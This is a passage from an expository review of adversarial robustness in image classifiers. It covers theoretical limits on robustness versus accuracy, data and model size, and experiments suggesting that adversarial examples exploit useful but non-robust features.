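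A broader comparison also found only a weak link between models' robustness and their similarity to people. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, scored 144 models on 105 benchmarks, including comparisons with brain recordings and human behaviour. They then ran AutoAttack on ImageNet images with budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 6% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest budget and practically none at the largest. Average similarity to brain recordings explained 9% and 3% at the same two budgets.

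Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better, especially those that measure how a model responds to texture and whether it relies on shape. This is only a correlation, and the adversarial training that some of the models had gone through may have produced both the robustness and the more human-like response to texture. The attack budgets were also at most a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models at the top of the leaderboard. Hoak and colleagues left out seven models with a front end that imitates the first stage of the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. They suspect that earlier reports overestimated those models' robustness.

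## Theory: whether robustness must cost accuracy, data or model size

People could still recognise most of the attacked images that the record CIFAR-10 network got wrong, so those images contain enough information to classify them. This does not mean that a computer can learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Experiments can't rule out such a classifier, because an untested network might do better. A theorem can cover every possible classifier, but only for data that meet its assumptions, which photographs often don't meet.

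### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, x₁, and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

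The weak features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. With p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d (about 0.054), a single weak feature gives the right label 52% of the time. The average of all 3,072 gives the right label 99.9% of the time, because most of the noise cancels. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies mainly on the weak features.

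An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, about 0.11, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same change is far too small to turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1.

The limit for all other classifiers follows from a short argument. On clean inputs, the reliable feature agrees with the weak ones 95% of the time and disagrees 5% of the time. Let u be the classifier's error rate when they agree and v its error rate when they disagree. Its total clean error is

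$$\delta=0.95\,u+0.05\,v$$

After the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct reliable feature and weak features that point to the wrong class. They look the same as the clean inputs on which the two disagree. On those clean inputs, following the reliable feature was a mistake, and the classifier made it a fraction v of the time. On the attacked inputs the same choice is correct, so it gets a fraction v of them right. For the remaining 5%, all the features now point to the wrong label, and the classifier is right only a fraction u of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95v + 0.05u. For a given clean error, this is largest when u = 0 and v = δ/0.05, which gives

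$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta\;=\;19\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% on both. More training data can't raise these limits, because they hold even when the distribution is known exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training on this task gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

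Their experiments with real images show a similar pattern. A network with standard training reached 92.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. With only a few training images, adversarial training instead raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

The theorem assumes that no feature that survives the attack is more than 95% accurate. If such features could identify every photograph, the limit would not apply. The two classes also overlap, because normal distributions are unbounded and any combination of weak features can therefore occur with either label. Classes also overlap in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), which finds that robustness can lower clean accuracy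 even with unlimited data, for a broader family of normally distributed classes.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of theorems starts from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, and doesn't assume that robust features are unreliable. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator, so any region that covers half the sphere is a short distance from almost every point outside it. By the isoperimetric inequality, a round cap has the fewest points close to it among regions of a given size. A classifier's errors therefore can't be farther from the other points, on average, than if they formed a round cap.

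Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the task of classifying points by which of two spheres they came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that could only move points along the sphere found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to an error was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

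They proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}$$

Here d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21.

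The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues used 50 million points to train a network whose design suited the task, and the result was a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, the same design made no errors on 20 million random test points, but more than half of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range and adversarial examples remained.

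They also checked whether the geometry of MNIST imposes a similar limit. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers about 1% of the digits and has an average l2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. MNIST's geometry would therefore allow a network with a similar error rate to be far more robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

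Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that also covers classifiers with no errors. They treat an image as a point in a cube that has one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half the cube to some class, and images of that class are nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform random static. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance ε is at least

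$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the class were random static, U would be 1, and at the usual l2 budget of 0.5 the probability would be at least 85%. But photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous. If the images of a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would be above zero only for changes larger than about 26, in a cube whose diagonal is 55.

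For l-infinity attacks the bound is weaker still. At 8/255 it is below zero even for random static, so it is uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions of the cube nearly match the bound, so a better proof could not tighten it much.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether having more pixels makes robustness impossible, by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels. If the block is b pixels wide, the smallest l2 change that can fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the l2 norm of the image, so the larger digits are no harder to classify robustly. Ordinary networks were nevertheless much easier to fool on the larger digits, which they attribute to weak training. Networks on CIFAR-10 were far less robust than networks on enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values, even after adversarial training. They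 explain this by the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads them more widely through the cube.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth generator produces the images from a list of k normally distributed random numbers. "Smooth" means that moving these numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the probability that a change of size η or less can alter the classifier's answer is at least

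$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

For η = 2L this is 83%. The proof relies on a version of the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, in which flat-sided half-spaces replace round caps, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains. Whether 2L is a small change depends on k. With suitable scaling, a typical image has length about √k. If L = 1, the change is therefore 20% of the image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

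This bound also applies to people, since it holds for every way of dividing images into classes. If natural photographs came from a smooth generator with a very large k, some small changes would fool human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from such a generator. The experiments in which people hardly noticed attacks on ordinary networks are consistent with people being robust, but nobody computed those attacks against human vision.

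In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the assumptions of the concentration theorems on real photographs by shrinking the same images to a range of resolutions. As resolution rose, the images of each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images, contrary to those assumptions. Earlier theory had shown that a robust classifier can exist only if images are tightly clustered in this way, although clustering alone does not guarantee one.

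Yet adversarial examples became easier to make at higher resolution, in robust networks as well as ordinary ones. So the number of pixels matters in practice, but the concentration theorems don't explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how images are distributed in pixel space or how the networks are designed. One possible cause is the mechanism Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014, in which many tiny aligned changes add up, since it requires no particular distribution of images.

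A network's design can make it vulnerable to adversarial examples even without training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that such examples exist for various convolutional networks with random weights. The result leaves open whether training can remove them.

### How far apart the classes are

If every cat picture is far from every dog picture, a robust classifier must exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four datasets. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the l-infinity norm. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

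| Dataset | Closest pair, test and training image | Closest pair, training images | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

With a handful of duplicate or very noisy images removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, every remaining distance between images of different classes is more than twice the attack budget. An attacker therefore cannot turn images of two classes into the same picture.

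On the 0 to 255 scale, the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by 54 in at least one value. Suppose all possible cat and dog pictures are at least that far apart. An attacker who changes each value in a cat picture by at most 8 leaves it at most 8 away from the set of cat pictures and at least 46 away from the set of dog pictures. A classifier that picks the closest set would therefore correctly classify every clean and attacked image. Yang and colleagues proved this for any number of classes, provided the attacker can move an image by less than half the smallest distance between classes.

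Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to calculate the lowest possible robust error when some images of different classes are close together. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching two collections with the smallest total penalty. Here, matching a cat with a dog has a penalty of 0 if the two images are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise. An attacker can turn both images in a zero-penalty pair into the same image halfway between them, so any classifier must get at least one of the two wrong. If at most 100 such pairs can be formed from 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs without using any image twice, the best possible classifier makes 100 errors in 2,000, or 5%.

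According to Yang and colleagues, such calculations give a minimum error of zero on standard datasets at the usual budgets. For the CIFAR-10 training images, this also follows from the table, because no pair is close enough to force an error until the budget reaches about 27/255. Such methods had long been limited to counting errors, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that there had been little work on comparable limits for cross-entropy and other common training losses.

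A minimum error of zero on collected images is a weak result. The classifier in the proof needs the complete set of possible cat pictures, and the training set has only 5,000. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to some dog in the training set than to any of the cats. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference among their 3,072 values, so photographs with different backgrounds are usually far apart whatever they show. Collecting more images can reduce the distance between the closest pair but never increase it. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness for all possible images, but argue that very close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

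Some of the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 seemed to show an object of a different class, which is a reason for caution. If a picture that started as a horse but now looks like a dog counts as a possible dog picture, then horses and dogs are not separated at this budget. This overlap is missing from the collected images because a camera would rarely take such a picture. A classifier that scored 100% on the benchmark might exist, but it would have to label some pictures that look like dogs as horses.

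Yang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the training methods. In their experiments, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the test accuracy of TRADES under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% but did not help plain adversarial training. The gain fits the other evidence of overfitting, but 52.3% is still far from the 100% that their theorem allows.

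A result from October 2026 drops the requirement that classes be separated. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two ideal classifiers for a task with two classes. One makes the fewest possible errors on clean inputs, and the other makes the fewest possible under attack. Each divides the space of inputs into two regions, A₀ for the clean classifier and A_ε for the robust one. They proved that within any bounded part of the space, the distance between these regions satisfies

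$$\mathrm{dist}(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\;\le\;\begin{cases}C\sqrt{\varepsilon}&\text{if the boundary of }A_0\text{ may have corners}\\ C'\varepsilon&\text{if the boundary is smooth}\end{cases}$$

The distance is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore cuts the largest possible shift to a tenth if there are corners, and to a hundredth if there are none. Morris and colleagues call this shift a loss of "geometric accuracy", but it is a distance, not a percentage of images. A small shift could change the answers for many images if most lie near the boundary, or for none if no images lie there.

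The result is therefore compatible with the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved. In the task used for their proof, the attack can move most inputs across the boundary of an accurate classifier, so a small shift in distance can still mean a large loss of accuracy. Morris and colleagues describe the limit as one for linear classifiers, but the proof covers every classifier.

Photographs don't clearly meet the assumptions here either. The theorem requires images of at least one class to occur everywhere in the space, and its constants depend on the data and the number of dimensions. For classifiers that learn from a finite sample, the number of examples the proof requires grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). With ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, that is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ images. The theorem makes a large unavoidable loss of accuracy less plausible, but it isn't evidence that existing datasets are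 big enough to avoid a large loss.

### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a task that a classifier can learn from a single example, but can learn robustly only from many. The label y is again +1 or −1. Each input is a list of d values with a class pattern θ hidden in noise:

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g$$

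Here g is random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets its strength. The length of θ is √d, so its entries are typically about +1 or −1.

When d = 3,072 and σ = 4, the noise in each value is four times as strong as the pattern. A classifier can set its weights from a single labelled example, w = yx, and classify a new input by the sign of its weighted sum. The pattern contributes about 3,072 to this sum in the right direction, while the noise has a standard deviation of only about 900, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

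But the weights are also mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them. An attacker who changes each value by ε can shift the sum by ε times the total size of the weights, which is about 10,100 here. A typical input changes label once ε reaches 3,072/10,100, or about 0.30. Averaging the weights from 16 examples removes much of the noise and reduces their total size to about 3,600, which raises the required ε to about 0.86. A classifier that used the exact pattern could withstand changes of up to about 1.

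The noise in the averaged weights shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. It therefore takes about σ² examples to reduce it to the size of the pattern. One example is enough for ordinary classification as long as σ is at most of order d^(1/4). At that noise level, σ² is of order √d, which is where the extra examples come from. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number n needed for robust learning satisfies

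$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\;n\;\le\;c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants and ε is at most about a quarter of the pattern's strength. The lower limit holds for every learning method. With fewer examples, the expected robust error is almost 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Other data can behave differently. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, somewhat like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so it can again learn from one example. On MNIST, adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network gave nearly the best published robustness at a budget of 0.1. Rounding colour photographs to two levels would destroy much of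 the picture, because they have many intermediate values.

CIFAR-10 resembles the noisy task in one respect, since extra images raised robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy. With 3,072 values per image, √d is about 55, and dividing by log d reduces this to about 7. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so these figures give only the scale, but the record network's synthetic images outnumbered the real training set by a far larger factor. If CIFAR-10 behaved like the noisy task and synthetic images were as good as real ones, a shortage of examples should no longer be much of a problem, but at least one of these conditions probably fails.

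The theorem concerns how many examples learning takes and does not set a ceiling on robustness. In the noisy task, a classifier with enough examples gets at most 1% of attacked inputs wrong. Kumano also finds that robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction to come equally close to its own lowest possible error.

### How large the network must be

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude that robust training needs many parameters as well as a lot of data. A rule that is right on nearly all inputs can be much simpler than one with no mistakes for an attacker to find. For example, in Gilmer and colleagues' work on spheres in 2,000 dimensions, a network half the size required for a perfect solution had estimated error rates of only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, but it couldn't avoid errors entirely. Morris and colleagues describe a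 related argument by Nakkiran, who attributes the loss of accuracy from robust training to classifiers being too simple.

The best-known theorem on network size comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. A network with a small Lipschitz constant responds gently everywhere, which limits what a small perturbation can do. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples, each with d values, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

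$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Inputs here have a typical length of about 1, so a smooth function that separates them can have a Lipschitz constant of around 1.

In a space of high dimension d with concentration of measure, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over nearly all inputs, so a given function of this kind has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching the random noise in n labels. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the formula L ≳ √(nd/p).

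CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters, about one per training image, can be large enough to memorise the labels, but its Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 55. This lower bound falls to 1.4 for one of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, which has 79 million parameters, and to 0.65 for their record network, which has 366 million. By this estimate, the largest CIFAR-10 networks already have enough parameters to fit the real training set smoothly.

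The theorem applies only to a network that fits the noise in its labels. The record network saw each of the 300 million synthetic images only once or twice on average, so it probably didn't memorise most of their labels. If it had memorised them all, the product nd would be about 920 billion, and the limit for the network would be about 50.

Whether the theorem matters therefore depends on the amount of label noise. Suppose two nearly identical photographs have different labels by mistake. A network that reproduces both labels needs a large Lipschitz constant, because its output must change over a very short distance. If the images determine their labels completely, there is no noise to fit and the theorem sets no limit. CIFAR-10 falls between these cases, because its labels are fairly clean but some photographs are ambiguous.

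The value of d is also uncertain. The proof assumes that the data vary independently enough to show concentration of measure in d dimensions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so an image has far fewer than 3,072 independent ways to vary, and a smaller "effective dimension" should replace d. If it were 30, nd would be 1.5 million, and a fairly small network would meet the condition.

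A small lower limit doesn't make a network robust, because the formula gives the smoothness that a network of a certain size could have, not the smoothness it will have after training. A large limit also doesn't prove that a network is fragile, since its output could change sharply only between photographs and stay almost constant close to them. Yang and colleagues estimated how much the output changed near CIFAR-10 test images, using a different scale. With the same network design, the average was 426 after ordinary training and 13 after training with TRADES, so the training method made a large difference.

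### What the proofs still allow

None of these theorems rules out high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at the usual perturbation budgets. A proof ruling it out would have to show that, in a large share of cases, an attacker can turn images of different classes into the same picture. The distances between collected images provide no evidence of this, although the invalid CIFAR-10 images suggest that a classifier with a perfect score would have to disagree with people about some photographs.

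A robust classifier may exist without anyone being able to find it. Yang and colleagues cite a constructed task in which finding an accurate and robust classifier takes much more computation than finding one that is merely accurate. Nobody has shown that photographs are like this, but if they are, robust accuracy could stay low despite ample data and large networks. The theorems also leave open whether photographs resemble the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which an attacker can reverse patterns that really predict the label, and answering that requires experiments on the data.

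## Data experiments: evidence for useful but non-robust features

In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, an accurate classifier is fragile because it relies on weak patterns that do predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs also contain such patterns, and that ordinary networks learn them because they help with classification. An attack would then work by altering these useful patterns. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the training images so that only certain patterns still predicted the label, then checked how well networks trained on those images classified ordinary photographs.

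### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the score points to the correct class, so ρ measures how strongly the feature agrees with the label on average. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if enough of that agreement survives the worst permitted change:

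$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to the image x, and the infimum is the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for γ = 0. An attacker can therefore make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

The toy task contains both robust and non-robust useful features. Its robust feature is right 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and an attack that changes the feature by 0.11 lowers this to 0.79. The average of the 3,072 weak features, after rescaling, is slightly more useful at 0.95, but the same attack lowers its usefulness to −0.95.

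In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Ordinary training puts weight on any useful feature, because its loss does not measure robustness. In adversarial training, perturbations make non-robust features indicate the wrong class, which raises the loss, so the network learns to rely on them less.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network

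Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a stand-in. They first trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5. Just before its class scores, the network reduces each image x to a list of numbers, g(x), and its decision depends only on that list. For every training image x, they searched for a new image x_r with nearly the same list:

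$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Suppose x is a photograph of a dog. The search starts from another training image picked at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusts its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's list for it is close to the list for the dog. The result goes into the new training set with the label "dog". The features that the robust network uses now match the label. Any other features should be left over from the truck, and since the starting images are random, they don't predict any class. This assumes that the search doesn't change those other features, which is only approximately true.

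They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training. As a control, they rebuilt the images a second time using an ordinary network's list instead. The table gives accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, l2 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
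| Original | ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt from robust network | ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the original images gave almost no robustness, but ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust network gave 48% accuracy under attack at the smaller budget. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps, and attacks with a different loss, lowered this by no more than 2 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be due to a weak attack. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so the rebuilt images did not merely encode the first network's weights.

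Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, treat the robust dataset as a counterexample to explanations that attribute adversarial vulnerability to a standard part of training, such as the optimiser or the ResNet design. Changing only the images, with all those parts still in place, made the network more robust. But the robustness came from a network that had already been adversarially trained, so the method does not replace adversarial training.

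Training on the rebuilt images also transferred only part of that robustness. Under attacks with a budget of 0.25, the new network correctly classified 77% of its training images, 62% of new images rebuilt the same way, and 48% of ordinary test images. About half of the drop from 77% to 48% therefore comes from the usual difficulty with new images, and half from the difference between rebuilt images and real photographs.

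Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with l-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network, trained on the rebuilt data, reached 84.5% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, the level that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard tests. An adversarially trained network scored 61.6% at 8/255 under the same attack. Rebuilding the data therefore gives some robustness to small changes but almost none at the leaderboard's level.

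### Dogs labelled "cat"

The robust dataset shows that the choice of images affects robustness, but not that the fragile patterns are useful in themselves. For that, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features point to the right class. They took an ordinary network C and used a 100-step PGD attack to push each training image x towards a chosen class t:

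$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon} L_C(x',t)$$

The budget ε was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet. Each altered image went into the new training set with t as its label. In the "random" set, t was a class picked at random, and in the "shifted" set it was the class after the image's original class on a fixed list. In the shifted Restricted ImageNet set, for example, altered dog images were labeled "cat" and altered cat images were labeled "frog".

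The attack slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog until network C classifies it as a cat, though a person still sees the same dog. In the shifted set, this photograph and those of all other dogs are labeled "cat". A new network then trains on this set in the ordinary way. It can fit the labels by learning that dog-shaped things are "cats" and cat-shaped things are "frogs", or by learning the faint patterns that the attack added.

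The test uses unaltered photographs with their true labels. A network that had learned the shapes would classify a photograph of a cat as "frog". A network that had learned the faint patterns could classify it as "cat", but only if unaltered photographs of cats contain the same patterns as the altered photographs of dogs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy (%) |
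|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Shifted targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the network learned a lot about ordinary photographs from both altered sets. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones, so the effect is reproducible, though its size varies. The original networks also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set, so the result is unlikely to depend on quirks of the standard one.

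The Restricted ImageNet figures have to be read more carefully, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in it are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%. But training on the new labels would not have favoured that answer, because random targets are equally common for every class, and in the shifted set only the insect images are labelled "dog".

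The test photographs were unaltered, so whatever the new network responds to in real cats occurs naturally in those photographs. The network learned that response from altered photographs of dogs, so the attack must have added something to them that real cats also have and that helps to identify cats. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a meaningless quirk of network C could also have spread to the new network, but it would not have helped with real photographs.

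### Why the shifted set matters

The shifted set gives stronger evidence than the random one, even though networks trained on it are less accurate, because a network trained on the random set could be learning from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero before the attack. Pushing these images towards "cat" raises their average to 0.1, while the average for images labelled "dog" falls to −0.1. A network could learn from this small difference and use the feature to recognise real cats.

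With shifted labels (here, swapped), all the images labelled "cat" are dogs, and the attack raises their score on the robust feature only from −1 to −0.9. The robust feature is still strongly associated with the wrong class, so learning it lowers accuracy on real photographs. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore hard to explain by robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this with a second shifted set, made by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. Such attacks add few useful fragile patterns. A network trained on this set scored only 5.8% on the CIFAR-10 test images, but 65.5% when the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so it had mostly learned to match visible shapes to the wrong labels. The network trained on the first shifted set scored 43.7% with the true labels and 16.2% with the shifted ones. It more often relied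 on patterns that people can't see than on visible shapes when the two pointed to different classes.

The shifted set also closes a loophole in the definition of a non-robust feature. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless pattern can count as useful and non-robust, although its useful part isn't fragile. An attack would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the shifted set would then connect the robust part with the wrong class and do badly on real photographs, but this didn't happen.

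These experiments show that an ordinary attack can alter patterns that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove every adversarial example works this way. The experiments also don't establish how much a normally trained network relies on such patterns when it can also use visible shapes. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) offers another interpretation, that the result is a special case of a network learning from another network's errors.

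### Why attacks carry over between networks

Useful non-robust features also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. If a faint pattern helps identify cats, separately trained networks are likely to learn it, and adding that pattern to an image of a dog will mislead all of them. If attacks instead exploited accidents of one network's training, there would be no reason to expect them to fool other networks.

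Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the shifted CIFAR-10 set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. They trained networks of five designs on it and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of the same designs. The attacks more often fooled the designs that had reached higher accuracy after training on the shifted set. This evidence is only suggestive, because five designs are a small sample and some may learn any kind of pattern better.

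Nakkiran (2019) ran the opposite, more direct test by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues repeated this using an attack loss with one term that pushes the attacked network towards the target class and a second that keeps a group of similar networks on the original class. Training on the resulting images gave 11.3% test accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with shifted ones, about what guessing would give. Removing the ability to transfer thus removed the useful signal, which means that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features.

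Attacks also transfer less well between some network designs. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), attacks made for convolutional networks do not easily fool vision transformers, and vice versa. The paper attributes this to convolutional networks relying more on local texture and transformers relying more on relationships across the whole image. This is compatible with the feature account if networks with different designs learn different fragile patterns from the same data. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this, saying that only certain architectures may be able to learn some useful non-robust features. In that case, changing the architecture could change which attacks work without removing the vulnerability.

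### What adversarial training gives up

If fragile patterns help to classify ordinary photographs, a network that stops using them should become less accurate. Adversarial training did reduce the ResNet-50's clean accuracy, from 95.25% to 90.83%. The loss is small compared with the 63.3% that a network reached with random targets, because the two kinds of clue overlap. A cat's shape and its faint patterns usually both indicate "cat", so ignoring the patterns reduces accuracy only when the shape is not clear enough.

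Ilyas and colleagues also suggest why robust training needs more images. A network that ignores the fragile patterns has less usable information in each image, so it needs more images to learn equally well. This explanation fits the gains that Carmon and colleagues got from extra images.

But non-robust features don't make the loss of accuracy unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two features, one useful but fragile and the other able to separate the classes perfectly, even under attack. Ordinary training produces a fragile classifier that uses both features, while adversarial training produces one that ignores the fragile feature and makes no errors, with or without an attack. If the robust features in photographs were this good, useful non-robust features would put no ceiling on robust accuracy, but the experiments with altered training sets can't show whether the robust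 features are that good.

### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a task simple enough to solve mathematically. Each class is a cloud of points with a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. One cloud has its centre at μ and the other at −μ, and both have the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction:

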